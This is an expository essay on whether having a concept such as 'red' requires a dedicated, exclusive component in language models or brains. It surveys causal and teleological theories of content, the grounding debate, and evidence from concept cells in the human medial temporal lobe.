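# Do concepts need dedicated components? Internal representation and meaning in neural networks

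## What the question asks

If a system can tell red things from other things, talk about red and reason about it, must some part of the system stand for red? And must that part respond to red alone? Philosophers of mind and researchers who study neural networks both ask these questions. For most of their history, the questions concerned brains and imagined machines. They now also concern large language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers can record and alter the numbers inside these programs far more completely than they can record a brain's activity.

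A language model given the words "a ripe tomato is" will very probably continue with "red". A program could reach the same correct answer by counting, since "red" follows those words in ordinary text more often than "blue" does. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) reject the deflationary view that language models do little more than this on a vast scale, partly because the task of predicting text does not determine how a model does it. The correct answer therefore leaves open what has to be true inside the model for "red" to count as a word it understands.

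### Words, concepts and vehicles

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of one. "Red" is usually a single token, while a rarer word such as "vermilion" may take several. A concept is whatever lets a system treat different instances and descriptions as the same thing, and think or reason about it. The concept of red is therefore distinct from the word or token "red". People can use the word without meaning the colour, as when they say a company is in the red. They can also refer to the colour in other ways, such as "the shade of fresh blood" or the French "rouge".

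The word "whatever" matters because it leaves open whether a concept is an inner item. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines concepts more narrowly as mental representations, "physical particulars" in the thinker that refer to things in the world. According to its entry, this is now the standard view, rather than the older idea that a concept is an ability. The definition is reasonable enough as a convention for psychology, but it would settle half of the question by definition, because anything with a concept of red would then have an inner item for red.

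The same entry distinguishes a concept from a conception, which is the body of information a thinker has about what the concept refers to. Someone who learns that Mars looks red adds to their conception of red but keeps the same concept. Similarly, a part of a network that responds to fire engines might belong to the network's conception of red without being its concept of red.

The content of an internal state is what it is about, for example the colour red. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. The word "red" printed in black ink is about the colour red, but its vehicle is black. People confuse the two more easily in neural networks than on a page. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, notes that machine-learning researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for the content.

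### What there is inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers learned during training. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each list, so that the list at "is" comes to reflect the tomato and its ripeness, and also transforms each list separately. At the end, the model converts the list at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "red" gets one of the highest.

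The model's activity at any layer is a list of numbers, one from each neuron, or unit, in the layer. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of the layer's neurons. If a layer has three neurons with activities 2, 5 and 1, and a direction has weights 0.6, 0 and 0.8, then multiplying each activity by its weight and adding the results gives 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2, which is how active the direction is. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. A direction could therefore track red even if no single neuron did.

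A "feature" here is a direction that some method has picked out as one unit of representation. The usual method is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a layer's activity into simpler parts. The word "feature" refers to the direction itself, not to what it represents. "Component" covers neurons, directions and features.

### Four claims in one

The exclusivity claim is that having a concept requires a component that responds to that concept and to nothing else. The closest idea in philosophy is a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) attributes to Fred Dretske: an organism represents that something is so when it has a subsystem "whose function it is to enter state A only if P holds", and the subsystem is in that state. Dretske's condition allows for errors because the "only if" describes the subsystem's function, and a red-detector that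 responds to an orange still has its function even though it has failed to perform it. That detector would not satisfy the exclusivity claim, which concerns what a component actually responds to.

At full strength, the idea of a dedicated component for red combines four requirements:

1. Own component: some component has red as its content.
2. Exclusive response: the component responds to nothing except red.
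3. Invariance: it responds to red in every guise, in any language, description or picture.
4. Use: the system uses the component in producing its behaviour.

A researcher can test a component for exclusive response, invariance or use even if it turns out to represent something other than red. So a component can meet any one requirement while failing the rest, as some invented cases show.

Suppose an engineer reserves one neuron to mark red, trains it carelessly on photographs, and never connects its output to anything. It fires for orange traffic cones, doesn't fire for the written word "red", and has no effect on the network's output. If a neuron's intended purpose can determine what it represents, this one still represents red, just as a faulty smoke alarm is still a smoke alarm. In that case red has its own component, but nothing else on the list is true.

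Suppose a neuron responds only to the English phrase "red tomato". It fires only when red is mentioned, so its response is exclusive. But its content is that one phrase, it doesn't respond to red in any other context, and we can suppose that no later layer depends on it.

A direction could be invariant for red because it responds to colour in general. This normally inactive direction would become active for red in any language or image, but it would do the same for green and blue.

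A model can also use a component when answering questions about a concept, even if the component doesn't track that concept. For example, a neuron for ripe fruit might raise the probability of "red" after "a ripe tomato is". Silencing it would make the model's answer less reliable, but the neuron would be just as active for ripe bananas and inactive for fire engines.

An experiment that establishes one of these properties therefore leaves the others to be shown. As stated, the exclusivity claim makes an exclusive component necessary for having a concept, so a single system that plainly has the concept and lacks the component would refute it. The alternative claim, that an exclusive component is sufficient for having the concept, is hard to believe. A sorting machine on a tomato farm may have a sensor that closes a circuit for red fruit and for nothing else it encounters. The machine uses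 this signal, but it can't connect the red of a tomato with the red of blood or draw any conclusion from it.

The modest version treats exclusivity as evidence. Finding an exclusive component would be some reason to think that a system separates red from orange, and failing to find one would be some reason to doubt it. How much doubt depends on how often systems that have a concept lack such a component, which only experiments can settle.

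Yetman gives a reason to doubt the necessary version. On his account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour towards the thing, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind the behaviour. He offers these conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. None of them requires the state to be exclusive to that thing. The information condition is easy to meet without exclusivity because it requires only that the mutual information between the state and the thing be above zero, meaning that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

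Suppose that 10 of 100 passages concern red, and that a component is active for those 10 and for 10 others about orange. The chance that a given passage concerns red is one in ten. It rises to one in two if the component is active and falls to zero if it is inactive. The component is therefore very informative about red, even though half of its responses are to orange. If Yetman's conditions suffice, a system can represent red without an exclusive component. He leaves open whether such a representation amounts to a concept, so the argument weakens the exclusivity claim but does not refute it.

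### Why look inside at all

The best-known argument that a model's internals would matter even if it always used "red" correctly comes from the philosopher Ned Block. His 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation a person could type in an hour, all written down in advance by programmers. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply from the interrogator, it searches again for conversations that match the whole exchange so far. Its responses are always sensible, but Block judged that the machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead, has "the intelligence of a toaster". It types "red" when asked the colour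 of a ripe tomato because a programmer once wrote down that exchange, so the intelligence behind the answer is the programmer's.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of conversations would be too long. Block roughly estimated that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences. At a hundred sentences an hour, the list would contain 10^1500 hour-long conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replied that his argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is.

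No existing language model is Blockhead outright, because a few trillion stored values can't hold a table that large. Block also described a hybrid that is harder to rule out. It combines a smaller store of conversations with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's early program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to keywords. Beckmann and Queloz think that language models do contain memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. They suggest asking, task by task, which kind produces the model's answers, and one good answer about tomatoes isn't enough to tell.

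Blockhead gives a reason to look inside a system, but it gives little support to the exclusivity claim. Block imagined Martians who behave as we do but process information differently, and he thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument rules out one way of producing behaviour without requiring any other in particular. He admitted that he couldn't say what the missing "richness" of processing is, and nothing in the example suggests that it is having one component per concept.

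Some philosophers reject even the limited conclusion. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing. This is hard to defend, since Block stipulated that the machine always answers sensibly.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) went further than Block and denied that any program could be enough for understanding. He imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, in a closed room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters by shape. He receives questions in Chinese, follows the rules, and sends out characters that pass for a native speaker's answers, but he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so running the program can't amount to understanding.

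The most common objection is that the man is only one part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know any Chinese. Defenders can reply that the system may understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, but Searle thought this assumed what they had to prove.

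Another objection puts the program in a robot with a camera, so that some of the symbols come from the world. To Searle, these would be meaningless shapes like the rest. Suppose one character reached him when, and only when, the camera faced something red. The character would satisfy the exclusivity claim, but he would not know that it meant red. If the Chinese room argument works, it works against programs with a dedicated red component as much as against programs without one. Searle's challenge is to explain how a symbol comes to have any content at all, and making a component respond more selectively does not explain that.

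### The case for behaviour alone

A long tradition in philosophy holds that a person's pattern of behaviour settles what they believe or understand, whatever produces that behaviour. Gilbert Ryle (1949) compared mental properties to brittleness. On his view, calling a glass brittle means that it breaks easily, not that some hidden state causes the breaking. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a broader version in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022). On this version, believing that there is beer in the fridge means being ready to act and react as someone with that belief would, such as by going to the fridge when one wants a beer and feeling surprised to find none.

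Carried over to "red", the view makes understanding a matter of picking the ripe tomatoes out of a crate, objecting to "blood is green", expecting traffic to stop at the light, and much else of the kind. Once the whole pattern is in place, no further question remains about a red component. (Schwitzgebel's inclusion of feelings makes his own version awkward to apply to a language model, since it is unclear whether a model feels anything.)

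Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson hold that whether a system has beliefs depends mainly on how an observer could interpret its behaviour. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and desires to it captures patterns that a description of its physics or design would miss. For Davidson, a believer is a being whose language and actions an interpreter could in principle make sense of without prior knowledge of its language or beliefs. Both accept that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, and that there may then be no fact about which is right. For example, a model's use of "red" might fit both an interpretation that counts brick as red and one that doesn't, with no further fact to decide between them.

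The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the appeal of such views with Rudolfo, an alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a party activist. It seems natural to credit him with beliefs about field goals and filing deadlines before anyone has examined his head. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) opens with a chess program whose designer complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description helped predict the rival's play, but no part of the rival program contained anything like that sentence.

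The chess case is strong evidence that not every belief needs its own internal representation, but it is weaker evidence about concepts. The program had many levels of explicit representation, and something in them probably stood for the queen. Similarly, a system might believe that ripe tomatoes are red without storing that sentence, and still need something inside it that represents red.

Behaviour-based accounts also face a problem that Roderick Chisholm raised in 1957: the same belief produces different behaviour in people who want different things. Someone who expects rain takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Similarly, a model that calls tomatoes blue may be confused about colour, or it may be playing a role that a user assigned. Many later dispositionalists accept the point and include other mental states in their descriptions, but they then no longer explain the mind in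 terms of outward behaviour alone. Blockhead also remains a problem for anyone who thinks that an hour of sensible conversation is enough.

In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel concedes that the rival position, representationalism, is probably dominant. Representationalists hold that believing something requires an inner representation with the right content and the right causal role. Schwitzgebel objects that this "overcommits on cognitive architecture", a criticism Downes quoted with approval in 2025. The exclusivity claim is much stronger, since a representationalist can accept that the vehicle for red also responds to other things.

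A dispositionalist still has a reason to examine the model's internals, because a disposition covers every conversation the model might have and testers can hold only some of them. If the model answers a question about tomatoes from a stored phrase, testers should expect errors when a question describes the fruit without naming it. They should expect fewer if the answer relies on processing the model also uses for blood, rubies and the word "rouge".

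## Does a component mean whatever makes it respond?

Suppose researchers find a component of a language model that is active when a passage mentions ripe tomatoes, fire engines or blood, and occasionally when it mentions carrots. They could conclude that the component stands for red and responds to carrots by mistake, or that it stands for "red or orange" and responds to them correctly. Its activity fits both conclusions, so choosing between them requires a theory of what gives an internal state its content. The simplest theory leads directly to the exclusivity claim.

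### From causes to exclusive response

The theory starts from natural signs. Smoke means fire because fire produces it, and the rings in a tree stump mean years of growth for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* adds the example of a photograph that looks equally like the identical twins Judy and Trudy but is a picture of Judy, because she was in front of the camera. Causal theorists hope to explain thought in the same way, so that a state is about red because red things cause it. Part of the appeal is that causes are physical, so a state could have content without anyone interpreting it.

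The argument for exclusivity needs a blunt version of this idea:

1. A state means whatever causes every one of its occurrences.
2. If orange things cause some of those occurrences, then what causes every occurrence is something red or orange, and the state means "red or orange".
3. A system with the concept of red needs a state that means red, and "red or orange" won't do.
4. Therefore the system needs a state that only red things cause.

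The conclusion follows from the premises. Someone who thinks of a concept as an ability could resist premise 3, but the argument depends mostly on premise 1, specifically on the word "every". *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this premise the crude causal theory.

Premise 1 wouldn't assign a clear meaning even to a perfectly exclusive component. Everything red is also coloured, so if something red causes every occurrence of a state, something coloured does too. The premise then assigns the state both contents, and many others, unless the theorist adds a rule for picking the narrowest.

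### If nothing is ever a mistake

A more serious difficulty is that premise 1 makes error impossible. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and forms the belief that a cat is present, a belief usually caused by cats. She is wrong. On the crude theory, however, the fox is one of the things that cause the belief, so the belief means "a cat or a small fox" and is true. In the same way, a carrot that activates a component for red becomes part of what the component means. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because every apparent mistake adds another "or" to the content. Jerry Fodor gave the best-known version of it in 1984.

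Many philosophers think that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent. Smoke can't misrepresent fire, but the sentence "the tomato is red" keeps its meaning when the tomato is green, and is then false. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, makes a similar distinction for neural networks. Their activity can covary with features of the world, but in one demanding sense of "representation" that Wu describes, a state represents something only if it can occur when that thing is absent and its occurrence then counts as a failure.

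This requirement undermines the argument for exclusivity. If a state that means red must be able to occur wrongly, then meaning red can't require that only red things could ever cause that state. A particular component might still respond to red alone, just as a good thermometer might never give a false reading. But the component's perfect record would show how well it does its job and wouldn't explain why that job concerns red.

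Some unwanted causes involve no error. If someone asks what colour a ripe tomato is, the listener thinks of red even if nothing in the room is red. The listener believes nothing false, yet a causal theory still has to exclude the question from the content of the thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* use a similar case, a question that makes someone think of a dog, to separate the disjunction problem from the problem of false belief.

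This is the ordinary situation for a text-only language model. Red things affect it only through what people have written. If premise 1 is read strictly, no component of such a model could mean red, however selectively it responded. Anyone applying the argument to language models therefore needs a looser version of the premise.

Some philosophers deny that there are colours in the world, and hold that our colour states respond to something else, such as the way surfaces reflect light. If they are right, nothing red has ever caused a state about red, yet people clearly have such states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Mendelovici's argument that states like these, which misrepresent in the same way every time, are at least possible. They would be reliable and useful, but they could not respond exclusively to what they represent, because it would never be among their causes.

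### Three ways to make room for error

Dretske began with a notion of indication as strict as premise 1. One state indicates another only if the other state holds and, given stable background conditions, has a probability of one whenever the first occurs. This is exclusive response stated in terms of probability, and under it nothing can "misindicate". He therefore defined representation by a state's function, which the state can fail to perform.

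In his account, the function comes from learning. Suppose a teacher shows a learner red and non-red things in good light, and corrects the learner until a certain inner state responds only to the red ones. If a carrot triggers that state after the lessons end, the learner has made a mistake, because the state acquired its function when only red could trigger it.

Fodor objected that no sharp line separates learning from having learned, since children mix right and wrong uses of a word for a long time. Engineers can draw such a line for a language model by freezing its learned values, but another of Fodor's objections still applies. If the teacher had held up a carrot on the last day of lessons, it would have triggered the state too. So the learner may have acquired "red or orange" all along, with the orange part untested. The teacher's intention to teach red can't settle the matter, because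 it depends on the content of the teacher's thoughts, and content is what the theory was supposed to explain. Wu adds that a state can take on the function of responding to red only in a system that already has suitable machinery, so the appeal to a learning period assumes part of what it should explain.

Language models also aren't trained through lessons like these. Their training text mentions carrots and tomatoes together, and no one withholds mentions of carrots until a component has learned to respond correctly to red.

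Fodor's own repair, asymmetric dependence, does without a learning period. It makes a state mean red if three conditions hold:

- It is a law that red things cause the state.
- If anything else causes the state, it does so only because red things do, and the reverse isn't true.
- This dependence holds at a single time, whatever the history behind it.

Suppose that orange things trigger someone's red-state because the person mistakes them for red. If the link between red and the state broke, the link with orange would break too. But if the person learned to tell tangerines from tomatoes, only the link with orange would break. The state therefore means red, no matter how often orange things trigger it. The last condition excludes cases like Pavlov's dogs, in which a bell came to cause salivation only because food already did. Fodor didn't want the theory to wrongly imply that salivation means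 food.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that some causes of a brain state don't depend on its normal cause. An electrode could produce the brain state that red normally causes, even in someone for whom red no longer causes it. Researchers routinely do something similar to language models by raising a component's activity directly, which is called steering. If steering counts as a cause, the second condition fails for every component that can be steered. Fodor's defenders could exclude such interventions, but they would need a reason that doesn't already rely on what the component means.

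The dependence itself also needs explaining. The obvious explanation, that the state means red and people mistake some orange things for red, is circular because the theory is supposed to explain the meaning by the dependence. In a neural network, the dependence may not hold at all. If a component responds to both colours because they produce similar activity in the layer below, cutting its link to either colour could leave the other link intact or destroy both.

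The third repair, teleosemantics, borrows the notion of function from biology. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because natural selection favoured pineal glands for doing so. Teleosemantic theories ground content in functions of this kind, though they disagree about where to look for them.

To decide what a state means, Ruth Millikan looks mainly at how other systems use it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive. The splash means danger because diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger. For Millikan, the signal only has to have matched danger often enough for the beavers that reacted to benefit. Since a needless dive wastes a little energy and missing a predator may be fatal, false alarms could even outnumber true ones without changing what the splash means.

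In 1992 Paul Pietroski described an imaginary case that is awkward for Millikan's theory. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy the state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because it keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that no snorf are about, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski thought this plainly wrong, because the kimu would eagerly join the snorf if there were a red flag among them. Millikan accepts the result and replies that the property a state represents can differ from the property that triggers it. For example, a tortoise recognises food by its look, even though nutritional value isn't visible.

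Karen Neander bases a state's meaning on how it arises. If selection favoured a visual system for entering a certain state in response to red, that state means that red is present, so on her theory the kimu see red. If a colour illusion produces the state when something grey is present, the state misrepresents the grey thing as red. Neander's description of the kimu is the more natural one, but she offers her theory only for sensory perception. A thought about tomorrow isn't caused by tomorrow, so concepts in general need some further account.

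According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to teleological theories is that biological functions are too indeterminate to settle what a mental state means. When a frog snaps at a fly, its internal state might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", because all three descriptions fit what its ancestors caught and ate. Millikan thinks the state means "food", while Neander thinks it means "small dark moving thing". A similar dispute could arise over whether an animal's state means "red" or "ripe" if all the ripe fruit in its past was red.

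No theory of this kind is generally accepted, but all of them allow a state to mean red even when orange things, like the carrot, trigger it. Dretske required the state to respond only to red things during the learning period, but not afterwards. Fodor, Millikan and Neander don't require this at any stage.

In a theory published in 1999 and limited to natural kinds, such as species, Robert Rupert holds that a mental term refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which a state occurs in four of six encounters with one kind, all three encounters with another, and one of four with a third. The state refers to the second kind, which caused it every time, even though the other kinds caused five of its eight occurrences. A similar rule for colours would allow a component to mean red even if most of its responses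 were to other colours.

### Red things, talk of red and the word "red"

Every causal theory of meaning also has to say which cause in a chain a state is about. When someone sees a red chair across the room, light from the chair excites the retina before any thought about the chair occurs. The thought correlates with the retinal activity at least as well as with the chair, yet it is about the chair. Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, or the distance problem.

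Dretske illustrated the problem with ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria down towards oxygen-free mud, which they need to survive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, they misrepresent where it is, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, they have done so correctly.

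A red tomato can affect a text-only model when a writer mentions its colour and the model processes the string "red". If every writer were truthful, always called the colour "red", and never used the word for anything else, a component that responded only to the string would also respond only to talk of red. Its activity would also match the presence of red things wherever the writers were. Even perfect exclusivity would therefore give no reason to favour any one of the string, talk of red, and red things as what the component means.

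Real text can separate some of the possible meanings of a component that responds to "red". If the component responds to the French "rouge" but not to "a company in the red", it follows the topic rather than the spelling. It is harder to separate talk of red from red things, because the model encounters red things only through descriptions. If the component responds to "the grass is red", written about green grass, it may be correctly representing what the sentence says or wrongly representing the grass.

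Dretske suggested that a state is about the distant thing if the creature can learn any number of new cues for it, because then no fixed list of nearby causes could be the content instead. A language model may pass a version of this test. If a user makes up a word for red during a conversation, the model may then treat it as a colour word, which counts against the idea that the content is just the string "red". But each new cue is another piece of text, so passing the test gives no reason to think the state is about the colour of things rather than talk of red. Philosophers also dispute whether this kind of learning solves the distance problem for animals.

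Neander determines what a state represents by asking which response was the means and which was the end. Selection favoured eyes that respond to light because that was a way of responding to objects, not the reverse, so the content is the object. For a model trained only to predict text, the means and the end seem to be swapped, since whatever it picked up about tomatoes was useful because it helped to predict words. Applied loosely to such a model, Neander's test would make its states about text. Millikan's approach seems to give the same result, because correct prediction is the only success this training rewards.

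### What training selects for

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, in which each string of symbols leads only to more symbols. He thought that the symbols in classical AI programs likewise depended on human interpreters for their meaning. Giving a concept its own symbol does not remove this dependence. In Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks in response to typed English, the word "red" was tied to one feature of the blocks, and only that feature, because a programmer had written code linking them.

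*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises Harnad's question again for language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols, and argues that some models can meet the challenge. Their summary of the same title, which followed the paper's publication in 2026, sets two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain. Evolution, learning or training must also have favoured the state because carrying that information was useful.

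They think ordinary text is enough for the information condition. People write about tomatoes partly because they have seen them, so text bears traces of the world. The indirectness is no bar in the human case either, since most people know about quarks only from books and teachers. (They grant that a model's complete dependence on other people's words is a substantial difference from the biological case.)

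For the selection condition they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers fine-tune models to be helpful and accurate, often by having people rate the answers. Suppose that a model is rewarded for saying that tomatoes are red and penalised for saying the same of carrots. An internal state that helps by carrying information about colour will tend to survive this training, and it then has the function of carrying that information. If a question about carrots activates the state and the model answers "red", the response is a mistake by the standard that training set. Fine-tuning would also order means and ends as Neander requires, since the words would serve to get the colours right.

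Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about models that have only learned to predict text. Their strongest example is a model trained to predict legal moves in a board game. It may develop states that track the positions of the pieces, because those positions determine which moves are legal.

Training may not count as selection, because natural selection works on a population whose members leave more or fewer offspring, whereas training adjusts a single network. Justin Garson has argued, for reasons unrelated to language models, that selection should include cases where some items persist and others don't, even if nothing is copied. If he is right, training probably qualifies.

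Beckmann and Queloz use the argument to address a problem that exclusivity doesn't solve. A model that learns to predict data from a complex process will develop some internal variables that correlate with parts of that process, so even a highly specific correlate needn't represent anything. Functions acquired in training would explain why activating a component for the wrong thing counts as an error. They also mention a less demanding account of correctness, on which it is enough that people can assess the system's uses of a concept as right or wrong.

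*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (Cojocariu, 2023) presents the most direct challenge. A frog goes hungry when its detector misfires, so its correction comes directly from the world. In fine-tuning, people correct the model, and the selection history is connected to the world through them. This objection can't be sufficient on its own, because parents and teachers also correct children who call carrots red, and the children end up with a concept of red. Cojocariu answers that a child already has a connection to the world, built up through encounters with things before any words, and that language only coordinates with it. That answer goes well beyond teleosemantics, and readers who don't share his view of experience have little reason to accept it.

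A narrower version of the objection is harder to answer. Raters reward answers they believe are right. If their mistakes about colour are consistent, a state that tracks their beliefs will be rewarded more than one that tracks colour. Where they make no mistakes, the two will be rewarded equally. The disjunction problem then returns, because the state could mean either "red" or "what raters take to be red". This resembles Fodor's complaint about the teacher's intentions. Checking answers against measurements of colour would reduce the problem, but the state could still mean either "red" or "what the instrument reads as red". The frog example shows that animal states are indeterminate too, so the problem counts against teleosemantics in general as much as against its use for language models.

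Wu is stricter and requires that a misrepresentation be a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. A rating comes from outside the network, although training builds its effects into the network. Whether that meets Wu's requirement depends on how much of an animal's standard of success is its own, since natural selection is outside the frog too.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts much of the argument but thinks it treats reference too much as a link from one representation to one thing. He thinks people refer to something through a whole profile of descriptions, distinctions, corrections and inferences. He argues that a network with finitely many numbers has to spread such profiles over many components, and may store several profiles in the same components. If so, no component would need to respond to red alone, and asking what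 a single component means may be the wrong question. Rhee treats the findings from inside language models as indirect evidence for his view, and this part of his argument depends on how networks actually store what they learn.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the argument achieves if, as Coelho Mollo and Millière insist, it doesn't show that a model understands anything. The argument still bears on the exclusivity claim. If a state's content depends on what training favoured it for, two components with identical records of activity could mean different things, and one of them could mean red even if it occasionally responded to carrots.

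The same reasoning can also count against finding human concepts inside a model. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that training may produce contents that don't match human concepts, because a model can track whatever matters for prediction or reward without dividing the world as people do. A component that responds to tomatoes, blood and sometimes carrots might therefore be responding correctly to all three, with a content that no English word expresses.

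## Does each concept need its own neuron?

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one complex and meaningful thing, such as the sight of one's grandmother. In *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, Gross traces the name to a parable that the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told in 1967, in which a surgeon erases the idea of "mother" from a patient's brain by destroying several thousand neurons that represent it. Most neuroscientists reject grandmother cells, but since 2005 they have had to explain some human neurons that closely resemble them.

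### Localist and distributed codes

The standard definitions of localist and distributed codes come from a 1986 chapter by Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland and David Rumelhart, quoted in Plaut and McClelland's *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*. In a localist code, each entity has one unit, such as a neuron, and each unit represents one entity. In a distributed code, each entity produces a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities.

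Whether a code is localist or distributed depends on which entities we ask about. Plaut and McClelland illustrate this with an early model of reading that has one layer of units for letters and another for words. The word "time" has its own unit in the word layer. It also activates four letter units, each of which responds to other words with that letter in that position. The letter layer is therefore localist for letters and distributed for words.

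Most localist theories also allow many redundant copies of each dedicated unit, as Lettvin's parable did, so counting the neurons that respond to red can't settle whether any is dedicated to it. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015), in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, separate two properties that people often confuse. A code is sparse if each thing activates a small share of the neurons, and selective if each neuron responds to few things. The exclusivity claim is about selectivity, which a sparse code can lack. If ten neurons in a million respond to red, and each also responds to a hundred other things, the code for red is sparse but unselective.

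### The Aniston and Berry neurons

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded the activity of neurons in eight patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the patients' seizures began, and fine wires on the electrodes picked up signals from nearby neurons in the medial temporal lobe. This region, which includes the hippocampus and amygdala, is important for long-term memory.

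Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. When a picture made a neuron respond, the team showed three to eight different pictures of the same person or thing in a later session, mixed with other pictures. These later sessions used 89 pictures on average, each shown six times for one second each time.

The recordings contained 343 single neurons and 650 "multi-units", signals that may combine several neurons. Only 132 of these 993 units responded to any picture, meaning they fired more than five standard deviations above their resting rate. On average, a responsive unit reacted to 2.8% of the pictures it was tested on.

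One neuron in a patient's hippocampus responded to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, and to none of the other 80 pictures. It fired about five times in the 300 milliseconds when its response was strongest, and was almost silent otherwise. Those 80 pictures included photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, so the neuron did not always respond when she was in view.

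A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and the letters of her name. It responded to Berry dressed as Catwoman, but not to other people in that costume. The photographs, drawing and letters share no simple visual property. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. By a statistical test, only 51 of the 132 units that responded did so reliably to different pictures of one person, landmark, animal or object. Eight of those 51 responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object.

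A third case shows why it can be hard to tell whether a response is exclusive to one concept. One multi-unit responded to pictures of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, but the patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House. Classifying the pictures by what they actually showed would suggest that the signal represented two buildings, even though it matched the patient's identification of them as one.

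The experiment shows less about what the neurons do. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that patients who lose parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally have no trouble perceiving pictures. The neurons may therefore help to form memories about Aniston, while recognising her depends on other parts of the brain.

### Why a hundred pictures aren't enough

A neuron that responded to only one person in this experiment might also respond to many things the patient wasn't shown. Suppose the patient can recognise 10,000 things, and the neuron responds to Aniston and 49 others. If the experiment shows Aniston and 80 of the remaining 9,999 things, picked at random, there is about a 67% chance that none of the 80 will be among the 49, and the neuron will seem to respond only to Aniston.

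The number of responsive units found in these experiments also counts against each neuron responding to only one thing. If every neuron responded to one thing out of 10,000, researchers should find a responsive unit in fewer than half of sessions with 42 units and 88 pictures. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, report an average of 7.9 responsive units in sessions of that size. Some of the difference must arise because researchers chose pictures of people and places the patients knew, but familiarity would need to have a very large effect to explain all of it.

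Waydo and colleagues estimated how many things a typical neuron responds to. They defined sparseness, *a*, as the probability that a neuron responds to a randomly chosen thing. An exclusive neuron would have *a* = 1/*U*, where *U* is the number of things the person can represent. They began by treating every value of *a* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update on the recordings. If a neuron responds to *r* of *S* pictures, the probability density for *a* is

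(*S* + 1) × C(*S*, *r*) × *a*^*r* × (1 − *a*)^(*S* − *r*),

where C(*S*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* pictures from *S*. For a neuron that responds to one picture in a hundred, the most likely value is 1%, but values several times smaller or larger remain plausible. They extended the method to neurons recorded together and applied it to 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients.

The average estimate was that 0.54% of neurons in the medial temporal lobes respond to a given picture. Since these lobes contain around a billion neurons, a typical picture would activate about five million. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. With a looser criterion for a response (three standard deviations instead of five), the estimate rose to 1.2%.

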